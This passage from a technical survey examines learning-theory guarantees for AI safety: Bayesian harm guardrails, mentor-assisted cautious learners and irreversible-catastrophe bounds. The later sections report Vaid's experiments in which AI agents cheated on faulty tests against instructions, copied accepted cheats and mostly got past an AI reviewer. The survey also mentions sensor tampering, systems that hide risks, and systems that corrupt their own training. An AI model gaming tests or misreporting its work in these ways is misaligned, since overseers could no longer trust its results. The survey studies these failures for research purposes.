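The makers don't know which of their three theories is true, so they use the smallest prior weight, 10%. For a δ of 0.1 they need α below 0.01, say 0.009. This excludes the rough theory, and the limits are 90% for the valley and 1% for the detour. Greater confidence requires a smaller α, which lets less likely theories into the set. For a δ of 0.01 they need an α of about 0.0009, so the rough theory is back in the set and the limit for the detour rises to 10%.

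Bengio and colleagues also give a cruder bound, calculated by taking the highest product of weight and predicted harm and dividing it by δ times the true theory's prior weight. When δ is 0.1, this bound is 85% for the detour and more than 100% for the valley.

### The exploding bandit

They tested the guardrails on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. All 1,024 possible lists have the same prior weight. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold set near the expected average reward of the best lever, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every lever. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

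With α close to 0, the guardrail based on the plausible set rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The i.i.d. rule, whose assumptions were false in this test, was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

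The theorem's guarantee applies only when α is below 1/1,024, in the range where the system is most cautious. Above that, the predicted limit still exceeded the true risk more often than the theory requires, but mainly for the safer levers. For levers with a true risk of 50%, the limit usually underestimated the risk when α was large. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the plausible set to a simple average, unless the makers want the guarantee and can accept a system that does very little.

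Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted any action with a risk of up to 10%. Twenty-five actions in a row with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion 93% of the time. Risk also accumulates over the drone's flights. To keep the total risk of 10,000 flights below 1%, the limit on each flight would have to be about one in a million, and every plausible theory would have to put the risk below that.

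### Missing theories and misread harm

The bound depends on realisability, so it can fail if the true theory isn't on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list contains only a theory with 70% heads and one with 30%. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes one theory about 10³⁷ times as likely as the other. The system is then practically certain of a false theory, and if the tosses continue forever, it will switch between the two infinitely often.

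A very long list reduces this danger but makes the prior weights tiny. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian system called Scientist AI, favours theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues mention one way to favour short descriptions, which is to halve the prior weight for each extra bit of program length. A theory that takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code, then has a weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. Suppose a rival theory of the same length differs from the truth as much as the rough theory differs from the calm one. It would typically stay in the plausible set for almost 10,000 flights.

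Nobody can compute such a posterior exactly. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a plain-language account, Bengio points out that approximations can get closer to it with more computing power and no additional data. But finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and the guardrail has to find the most pessimistic theory in that set before the agent can act. The agent might also learn to propose actions whose risk the approximation underestimates. The theorem allows any method of choosing actions only because it assumes exact calculation.

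The harm variable must also represent what the makers mean by harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which this variable records whether harm occurred with one in which it records whether a sensor reported harm. The two theories agree until the sensor fails, after which the data favour the sensor theory, which is wrong. If α is small enough, both theories are likely to be in the plausible set until the first failure. A guardrail that counts tampering with the sensor as harm could therefore block the first attempt to tamper, but it might not block a second.

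### LawZero's predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) develops the Scientist AI proposal into a safety argument for a trained network. The network learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. It treats most text as evidence that someone made a claim, and estimates separately whether the claim is true. A guardrail uses the network to estimate how much an output would raise the log-odds of harm compared with giving no output, and blocks the output if the increase reaches a threshold.

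This guardrail uses the posterior average, so it gives up the protection of the most pessimistic plausible theory. The new theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a network which systematically hides risks:

probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised networks are grouped by similar training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the greatest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that C is finite, but the argument for safety depends on both numbers being small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is small because causing a large-scale harm would take many coordinated underestimates. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the network for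 the effects of its predictions. To ensure this, each training run uses a fixed set of data, and observations made after deployment can enter only a later run.

The theorem leaves out harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it wouldn't cover a drone that crashed because the network misjudged a gust. It measures danger using the posterior's predictions, which may be wrong. A limit on each output doesn't limit the harm from a series of outputs, and the paper makes a separate assumption about that. LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, still describes guardrails for AI agents as something it expects the system to provide.

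### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

Excessive caution can also be permanent. If the drone's makers allow a crash risk of at most 5% and choose a δ of 0.01, the guardrail rejects both the valley and the detour. The drone then stays on the ground and collects no data that could change that decision. If a human pilot flew the detour safely fifteen times, those flights would remove the rough theory from the plausible set and lower the upper limit on that route's crash risk to 1%, which is low enough for the guardrail to allow it.

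Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let a reward-seeking learner get help from a mentor. Their agent selects theories in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among those theories. It lets the mentor decide instead when it estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better, or when its own worst-case reward is zero.

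This agent can avoid a catastrophe that nobody has described to it. For any event that is simple enough to compute, the list contains a twin of the true theory, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, the data can't distinguish the twin from the truth, so the ratio c between their weights stays fixed. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the set, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes the event for the first time on its own is at most

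(1 − β) / (c × prior weight of the true theory).

If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and its twin has a thousandth of that, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. The guarantee also requires that the mentor not cause the catastrophe, and it covers only the first occurrence. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either.

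Cohen and colleagues apply the same caution to imitation. Their learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the learner asks the mentor with the remaining probability. In a simulated travel agency with 531,441 possible models of the mentor, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, most of which required no decision. Clients leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes, but none left in any of 20 runs.

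### Delegation and traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains bounds for a finite run by restricting the problem. A trap is a state that permanently reduces what the learner can achieve. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if it can find traps only by entering them.

Kosoy adds an advisor who never enters a trap and who, in every state, takes the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor, and discards any whose probability falls below a threshold. It regularly draws a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates the decision to the advisor. A high threshold reduces delegation but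 makes the learner more likely to discard the true hypothesis, a trade-off similar to the choice of α above.

If the learner plans over about T rounds, its regret is of order T^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). This regret includes the full loss from a trap, because the environment never resets. But the constants are very large. One example has 100 hypotheses, ten actions, an advisor who picks the best action at least a tenth of the time, and recoverable errors that each lose about one round's reward. Even with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the regret bound in this example falls below the greatest possible loss only after about 180 trillion rounds.

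## Learning when a single mistake is irreparable

A drone with a 0.01% chance of crashing on each flight has a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 10,000 flights. That is a good record if a crash only breaks a propeller, but later safe flights can't make up for a crash that kills someone or destroys the only drone. Such a failure is a catastrophe, and a guarantee of sublinear regret is too weak to rule one out.

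Suppose a learner has a 1/√T chance of causing a catastrophe in each of T rounds, while a perfectly safe policy has none. The learner's total regret, its expected number of extra catastrophes, is √T, the usual rate for a good online algorithm. Over 10,000 rounds, this averages only 0.01 per round, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is (1 − 1/√T)^T, which is less than one in 10⁴³. As T grows, the average risk falls but a catastrophe becomes even more likely. To keep the learner safe, total regret must itself go to zero as T grows, a property known as subconstant regret.

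Total extra risk can't shrink during a run, so subconstant regret means that the total is lower for runs planned to be longer. A learner planning for a million rounds must be careful enough from the start that its extra risk over the whole run is lower than that of a learner planning for 10,000.

### Putting catastrophes into the payoff

An early bandit model, based on an idea of the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, gives catastrophes an enormous cost. Every action has a reward between 0 and 1 and a risk of catastrophe. The adversary may choose both after seeing the learner's probabilities for the round. The payoff is

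reward − risk/τ,

where τ is the tolerance for risk and may be as small as 10⁻²⁰. The regret bound for EXP3, the standard bandit algorithm, is proportional to the range of the payoffs, so here it would contain a factor of 10²⁰.

The model avoids this factor by letting the learner decide when to explore. In an exploration round, the learner observes the reward and risk of the action it picked but receives no payoff, as if a person or a simulator had assessed the action instead of letting it happen. In any other round, it receives the payoff but observes nothing. The learner runs EXP3 on a substitute payoff with the penalty, risk/τ, capped at z. It explores with a probability of at least risk/(τz), and with certainty if risk/τ exceeds z, so the cap never understates a loss that the learner actually incurs.

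With z = T^(1/6), the regret and the number of exploration rounds are both of order T^(5/6), however small τ is. For 10,000 rounds this is about 2,150, ignoring constants.

Sublinear regret is enough here because the payoff gives catastrophes such a large weight. With a τ of 10⁻²⁰ and 10,000 rounds, the learner never carries out an action with a risk above about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so its total risk stays below 10⁻¹⁵. This safety comes not from EXP3 but from the assumption that, before it acts, the learner has an overestimate of how often it should explore the action, which amounts to an overestimate of the action's risk. The sum of these overestimates must also stay within a constant factor of the sum of the ideal rates. Estimating risks of 10⁻²⁰ that well is most of the problem that makers need to solve.

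The model also requires one action that is free of risk in every round.

### A mentor and similar inputs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the risk estimates with a mentor. In each round the learner sees an input xₜ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe on input x, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run, and regret is the difference between two such chances:

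regret = Π μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μₜ(xₜ, learner's action).

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe for the whole run with probability 99.9% and the regret is 0.01, the learner avoids it with probability 98.9%. The learner never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The number of questions it asks must grow sublinearly with the length of the run, so it asks in a smaller share of rounds when the run is longer.

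The learner must also be able to apply an answer to inputs it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalisation, which means that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

| μₜ(x, mentor's action at x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action at x′) | ≤ L × (distance from x to x′).

Let the input be a wind reading between 0 and 1, and let L be 1. If the mentor took off at a reading of 0.30, then taking off at 0.31 is at most one percentage point less safe than whatever the mentor would do at 0.31.

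Some such assumption is necessary. Suppose the mentor stays down only when the wind is in one narrow, unknown range, perhaps because it makes the rotors resonate. Any takeoff in that range is fatal, and so is staying down outside it. A learner that asks few questions will probably not ask one inside the range, but it will eventually get a reading there. Plaut and colleagues prove that such a learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe over a long run, even with i.i.d. readings and a mentor whose policy is a single interval.

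### Why the mentor alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer if the number of questions is sublinear. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are i.i.d. and uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner knows L and every input in advance.

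The proof divides the range of inputs into f equal intervals. In each interval, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is also perfectly safe at the edges of the interval, but its payoff falls steadily to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, which is the steepest fall that local generalisation allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the right action in one interval doesn't help the learner choose in the next, so it has to guess in every interval where it hasn't asked.

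If a learner asks in 1% of a million rounds, L is 1, and the inputs are divided into 20,000 intervals, at least half the intervals contain no question. The learner guesses in those and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 250,000 wrong actions. Each raises the risk of catastrophe by 1/80,000 on average, and these risks add up to about 3.1. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is therefore about e^(−3.1), or 4%. With twice as many intervals as questions again, the chance is 73% if the learner asks in 10% of rounds and below one in ten trillion if it asks in 0.1%.

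The number of intervals must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With fewer intervals than questions, the learner could ask in every interval. With as many intervals as rounds, each wrong action would do so little harm that even a learner that was always wrong would have at least about a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Even without an adversary picking the inputs, the problem in this construction is hard because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Longer runs use more intervals, and each interval needs its own answer. The learner can succeed only if something limits the policies the mentor might follow.

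### Few mistakes and small mistakes

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that ordinary online learning can handle, which means a class of finite Littlestone dimension, or of finite VC dimension if the adversary is smooth. Their algorithm replaces the class with a finite list of representative policies and combines Hedge with a test of familiarity:

1. In a random sample of rounds, the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
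2. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks at the action the policy proposes.
3. It searches its past questions for the nearest input on which the mentor chose that same action. If this input is further away than a set threshold, the learner asks the mentor.
4. If the input is close enough, the learner takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, because policies that disagree with the mentor soon lose their weight. The familiarity test limits the size of each mistake. The learner acts without asking only when the mentor chose the same action on an input within the threshold distance of the current one, so local generalisation limits the extra risk to L times the threshold. Total regret is at most the number of mistakes times this limit.

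Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes in a million rounds when the input is one-dimensional. If L is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk of catastrophe, so the regret is at most about 0.01. The algorithm asks for help in about 10% of rounds.

The learner needs both parts. Without the familiarity test, any of the 100 mistakes could be fatal. A learner that had the test but not Hedge, and acted on any nearby answer, could take an extra risk of 0.0001 in each of the million rounds, and its chance of surviving all of them would be about e^(−100).

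The familiarity test doesn't lead to too many questions. In some cases the learner asks when its proposed action was wrong, and Hedge makes only a limited number of these mistakes. If the proposed action was right, the new input is further than the threshold from every earlier input that the learner asked about and got the same answer for. Only a limited number of points can lie that far apart in a bounded space, so these questions are limited too, although the limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

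### Thresholds against an adversary

Local generalisation also makes some problems easier than they are in ordinary online learning. When the drone had to learn the wind speed above which it should stay down, an adversary could use binary search to cause errors in half of all rounds. The adversary can still do this, but the wind speeds it chooses get closer to the mentor's threshold, where flying and staying down are almost equally safe, so the errors matter less and less.

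For one-dimensional inputs, Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm that uses this fact. It divides the input range into equal cells, asks a question the first time an input falls in a cell, and repeats the answer for later inputs in that cell. After it has used a cell a fixed number of times, it splits the cell in half and asks a question in the half that has no answer yet.

With a million rounds, the cells might be 0.00005 wide and split after 50 uses. Mistakes can happen only in the cell that contains the mentor's threshold. If L is 1, that original cell adds at most 50 × 0.00005 to the total risk, the half that contains the threshold after the split adds at most half as much, and so on, so the total is at most 0.005. The learner asks at most 100,000 questions.

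These figures include all constants, so this is one of the few catastrophe bounds that makers could use as it stands. For the 10,000 flights of the running example, cells 0.001 wide that split after 10 uses keep the regret below 0.02, and the learner asks questions on at most half the flights. It is not yet known whether some method works for every class of finite VC dimension against an unrestricted adversary.

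### Heaven or Hell

The payoff so far measures only safety. A useful drone also has to deliver parcels, and its actions affect which situations it faces next. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues study this problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They use a Markov decision process that never resets, so a learner that reaches a bad state may have to stay there.

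The "Heaven or Hell" example shows why the learner needs help. The learner chooses once between two actions. One leads to a state with high reward forever and the other to one with low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0, a learner that guesses has an expected regret of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

Ordinary regret would not count this loss, because every action in Hell is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues therefore make the same correction as policy regret. They start the learner and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path. A learner that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven then has a regret of T − 1.

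With a mentor, the example becomes easy. No input is familiar in the first round, so the learner asks the mentor, who shows it how to reach Heaven.

### From ordinary online learning to irreversible decisions

Plaut and colleagues prove their general theorem with three reductions, each turning a method for one problem into a method for a harder one. They start with an algorithm that learns the correct action after every round.

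The first reduction removes most of this feedback. The learner asks the mentor about a random sample of the T rounds, k on average, and passes only these to the algorithm. Since it checks about one round in T/k, it makes about T/k times as many mistakes overall as the algorithm makes on the sample. The class contains the mentor's policy, which is always right, so an algorithm for a class of Littlestone dimension d makes at most d mistakes on the sample, and the learner's expected total is at most dT/k.

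The second reduction adds the familiarity test. If the test uses a distance of ε, each remaining mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. This reduction works for any algorithm that makes few mistakes, whereas the 2024 proof covered only one version of Hedge.

In the third reduction, Plaut and colleagues leave the algorithm unchanged and prove that a learner which avoids catastrophes in this way also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Regret arises when the learner takes worse actions than the mentor would in the same state, or when it ends up in worse states. The learner makes few mistakes, which limits the first source of regret. For the second, the proof uses the fact that the learner never sees the payoffs, so the bound on extra risk holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including one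 that measures the chance of moving to any given set of states.

Suppose this bound is 0.03 for the whole run. Then in every round, the learner's probability of being in any given set of states differs by at most about 0.03 from what it would have been if the mentor had acted throughout. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in worse states reduces the learner's expected reward by at most about 0.03 per round, or 30,000 over a million rounds. The total extra risk over the run therefore limits the average reward lost per round, so a learner needs subconstant regret in the safety problem to get sublinear regret here.

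In the final theorem, the regret in reward and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for n-dimensional inputs, and the state space can be infinite. Kosoy's delegating learner also avoids traps, but its guarantee assumes finitely many states and hypotheses. However, Kosoy's learner can do better than a mentor who is safe but only sometimes right, while the final theorem only bounds how far the learner can fall short of the mentor.

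### The cost of extra dimensions

In the safety problem, the follow-up's bound on extra risk is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the table shows this factor and the share of rounds with a question for a run of a million rounds. The last column shows how many rounds it would take for both to fall to 1%.

| Dimensions of the input | Regret factor | Rounds with a question | Rounds needed for 1% |
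|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.32 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The one-dimensional learner makes about 32 mistakes and treats an input as familiar if it lies within 0.001 of one it has already asked about. In ten dimensions, that spacing would require too many questions, so the algorithm has to treat inputs up to 0.28 away as familiar. It then asks in more than half of rounds and still has no useful limit on the risk. With a thousand dimensions, far fewer than a camera image has, it asks in 99% of rounds.

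The omitted factors loosen the bound further. For i.i.d. inputs, a class of VC dimension 1 and an L of 1, they multiply 0.03 by about 15, which raises it to 0.47 even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the learner recorded examples at the start, so that it wouldn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

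### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to consult. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) instead gives the learner a ready-made policy and a choice in each round between running it and doing nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0. Running the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the learner sees a noisy version of the result. The policy works well on a central, fully familiar input, and other inputs are less familiar the farther they are from it. The policy's expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

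Liaw and Plaut prove that if extreme inputs are so common that the average distance is infinite, any learner that always runs the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms are learners of this kind, because they begin by trying every option once.

Caution doesn't always help either. Suppose a run lasts T rounds and every input is at distance T from the familiar one. The policy might earn 1 on every input, or it might lose LT − 1 each time. A learner that never tries the policy gives up T units of reward in the first case, and a learner that tries it even once loses about LT in the second. Whichever the learner does, its regret is linear in T in one of the two cases.

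Their algorithm handles i.i.d. inputs between these extremes. It marks out a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar input and does nothing outside it. It divides the region into small cells and runs the policy in each cell until the results show, with high confidence, that the policy loses there. After that, it never runs the policy in that cell again. With n dimensions, the regret is of order

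T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability of an input further away than ln T).

The second term is the reward that the learner may miss by staying out of unfamiliar territory. For any fixed distribution of inputs, this probability goes to zero as the run gets longer, so the regret is sublinear. In practice, however, the logarithms can make the first term large. With one dimension and all constants set to 1, it is 1.9 million after a million rounds, while a learner that always did nothing would lose at most a million. The first term drops below the number of rounds only after about 24 million rounds.

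In simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds, Liaw and Plaut compared their cautious algorithm with an ordinary bandit algorithm. The ordinary algorithm did well when extreme inputs were rare. When the inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, and the policy did worse on more extreme inputs, the ordinary algorithm had enormous losses, while the cautious one learned where to run the policy. If the policy in fact works everywhere, the cautious algorithm gives up roughly 24,000 units of reward over 500,000 rounds, because about 5% of Cauchy inputs fall outside the trusted region.

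This guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor because the learner still makes mistakes inside the trusted region, where one attempt can lose up to about L ln T. The assumption that rewards change gradually rules out a fatal loss near the familiar input. The trusted region also grows with the length of the run, so a learner takes greater risks in a longer run, whereas a learner with a mentor becomes more careful. Liaw and Plaut point out that any loss in their model is irreparable only for a fixed T, because a long enough run can always make up for it. This is not true of a death, which no number of later flights can make up for.

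### What the mentor has to provide

The mentor bounds all compare the learner with its mentor. If the mentor has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, a learner with no regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost perfectly safe. Bayesian methods have the same limitation. For example, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves sublinear regret relative to the best mentor, but guarantees only that the learner's own policy won't trigger a given simple event before a mentor does.

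The mentor must also be available for the entire run and answer before the learner acts. In the one-dimensional example with a million rounds, the learner asks roughly 1,000 questions because an input is unfamiliar, mostly early on if the inputs are i.i.d. The other 31,600 are random checks, which it makes at the same rate throughout. The learner becomes self-sufficient only in the sense that a longer run needs a smaller share of checks. A drone that has to decide within a fraction of a second can't wait for a human pilot, unless it can hover safely in the meantime. The mentor's answer must depend only on the current input, so the theorem doesn't cover a pilot who gets tired or changes their mind.

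The learner has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. If the class omits the mentor's policy and its best policy disagrees with the mentor in 1% of rounds, the learner makes 10,000 mistakes over a million rounds instead of about 32. Each mistake can add as much as 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe in that round, so together they could reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. A larger class is less likely to omit the mentor's policy, but it requires more questions to the mentor. It also requires more computing, because the basic algorithm keeps a weight for every policy on a list that grows exponentially with the class's dimension.

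The measure of familiarity is the hardest of these requirements to meet. The algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest earlier question with the same answer, not the value of L or a way to represent inputs as points in space. But this distance must be exact, and it must reflect danger. Two depth images may differ by a few pixels because one of them contains a power line. If the measure treats them as nearly identical, local generalisation fails, or holds only with a very large L. The regret bound is proportional to L, so makers who don't know L can run the algorithm but can't calculate how safe it is.

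Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. An imperfect detector might be good enough if its errors were unrelated to Hedge's, since a missed warning does harm only when the proposed action is also wrong. But an adversary can look for inputs on which both fail, and one such input may cause a catastrophe.

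## Whether trained AI systems meet the assumptions

The drone's makers could design their system to satisfy many of the theorems' assumptions. They wrote the list of policies, scored every flight from 0 to 1 and replayed each course in a simulator. Developers of large language models have less control. Their models have billions of adjustable weights, the errors range in severity from a misspelling to a deleted database, and often nobody finds out whether an answer was right.

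### Convexity and neural networks

Gradient descent's regret bound needs the loss to be convex in the weights, which can fail even for a network with two hidden neurons. Suppose the first neuron outputs x when the input x is positive and 0 otherwise, the second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network subtracts the second from the first. The network then outputs x for every input. Swapping the two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always outputs 0. If the task is to reproduce the input, the original and swapped networks have zero loss but the averaged network doesn't, which is impossible for a convex loss.

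Without convexity, gradient descent may still work well, but the GD√T bound no longer guarantees it.

Developers can avoid the problem by running Hedge over a finite set of trained models, as the drone's makers did with their 100 policies. With ten models and a million requests, the regret is at most 1,073 failures, or 0.11 percentage points of the failure rate. But regret is measured only against the best of the ten models, and the developers must run and score all ten on every request.

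If they score only the answer they use, a theorem in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies. For a fixed set of N models, it limits regret to at most √(2NT ln N), which is 6,786 failures here, or 0.7 percentage points. The theorem also allows new policies to join the set during the run.

Another option is to freeze every layer except the last. Common training losses are convex in the last layer's weights, so gradient descent's bound applies again, though it limits regret only against the best last layer for those frozen features. The bound on a changing policy's average conditional risk does not require convexity.

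### Updates in whole versions

Online gradient descent changes a model slightly after every round, but commercial language models are released as numbered versions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested AI agents built on five OpenAI releases, from gpt-4.1 to three variants of gpt-5.6, and could pin each release to a fixed snapshot. Li and colleagues also study agents with frozen weights, which adapt by writing lessons to a memory they later read.

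If a developer replaced its model once a month, it would make twelve choices a year, however many requests the model answered. Even if the loss were convex, with D and G both equal to 1, the bound on average regret would be 0.29 after a year. Reaching 0.01 would take 10,000 versions, or more than 800 years. Hedge over a set of fixed models avoids this problem because it can change their probabilities after every request.

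A model released in fixed versions is easier to certify than one that changes constantly, because each version stays the same long enough to test. However, a replacement trained from scratch would normally fall outside the region of weights that a method like SafeAdapt certifies.

### Costs and feedback

Regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. If a typical error has a loss of 1 and the worst has a loss of a million, the bound for the ten models rises from 1,073 to about a billion. Developers could cap every loss at 1, but a deleted database would then count the same as a misspelling. A better option is to restrict what the system can do so that even its worst error is small.

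Missing feedback also loosens the bounds. If users report the result of one answer in a hundred, the learner must give each report a hundred times the weight, which raises the regret limit in Li and colleagues' theorem tenfold, to 6.8 percentage points. The theorem also requires the reported scores to have the same average as the true losses. This requirement is unlikely to hold if users notice obvious mistakes more often than subtle ones, and Li and colleagues rule out such selection unless someone proves a correction for it.

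Wrong feedback can do more harm than missing feedback. If the scores are wrong for 1% of a million answers, the true regret can exceed the measured regret by 20,000 failures, because each wrong score may both hide a failure by the learner and add a false one to the comparator's count. The bound then no longer guarantees sublinear regret.

In an extreme case from Vaid's experiments, agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An automatic check accepted any program that passed the tests. Under this score, a policy that always cheats has a loss of 0 and an honest policy has a loss of 1, so a learner could achieve low regret only by learning to cheat. An AI reviewer that read the code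 approved only 1 of 172 cheats.

### Agents that copy one another

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether such cheating spreads. Of 60 agents working alone on a problem with a faulty test, 4 cheated. If the 60 were an i.i.d. sample, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the cheating rate at 26% with 99% confidence.

Other agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, before there was any code to read, 33% cheated. Vaid traced much of this to a sentence telling the teams that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Later, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The certificate of 26% would have been badly wrong, even though the models' weights never changed.

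A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Correcting the feedback afterwards only partly helped. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. After the AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats it read, 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats still cheated.

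Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. Among the rest, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

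This dependence greatly reduces the value of a large test. The networks contained 2,292 agents that Vaid had not planted. Hoeffding's margin at a delta of 0.01 would be 3.2 percentage points if all these agents were independent, but it is 44 points if only the 12 networks are independent of one another.

Ordinary regret also misses part of this dependence. Once a cheat is in the record, the comparator is evaluated with that cheat present, even if following the comparator from the start would have kept the record clean. Policy regret accounts for this difference, but the batching method works only against an adversary with a short memory. Although each record covered only one round, an agent that copies a cheat puts it into the next record, so the cheat's influence can last much longer.

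Clearing the agents' memory partly fixes the problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted by the check also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Warnings also help, but mainly before the check accepts a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

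Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore show that this kind of dependence can be strong, but they don't measure how often it arises in ordinary use.

### A safe model on the list

If developers ran Hedge over the three models in the table, and the record always showed three accepted cheats, even the best model would cheat about 68% of the time. A learner with no regret relative to that model could then cheat on about 6,800 of 10,000 tasks.

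Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Adding Opus 5.5 to the list would give Hedge a much safer comparator. With four models and 10,000 tasks, Hedge on average cheats at most 83 more times than the best model, if something like the AI reviewer counts cheats correctly.

Finding no cheating in 84 cases is still compatible with a cheating rate of up to 3.5%, or 350 cheats in 10,000 tasks. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the safest model in one setting may not be the safest in another. Refusing every request is a more dependable fallback where refusal does no harm, but the lost usefulness adds to the comparator's total loss, as it did for the grounded drone.

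### Christiano's low-stakes condition

Some safety arguments accept that a system will make errors but rely on further training to correct them before they add up to serious harm. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can never matter much. The system then only needs to behave well on average over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This definition excludes situations where a system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

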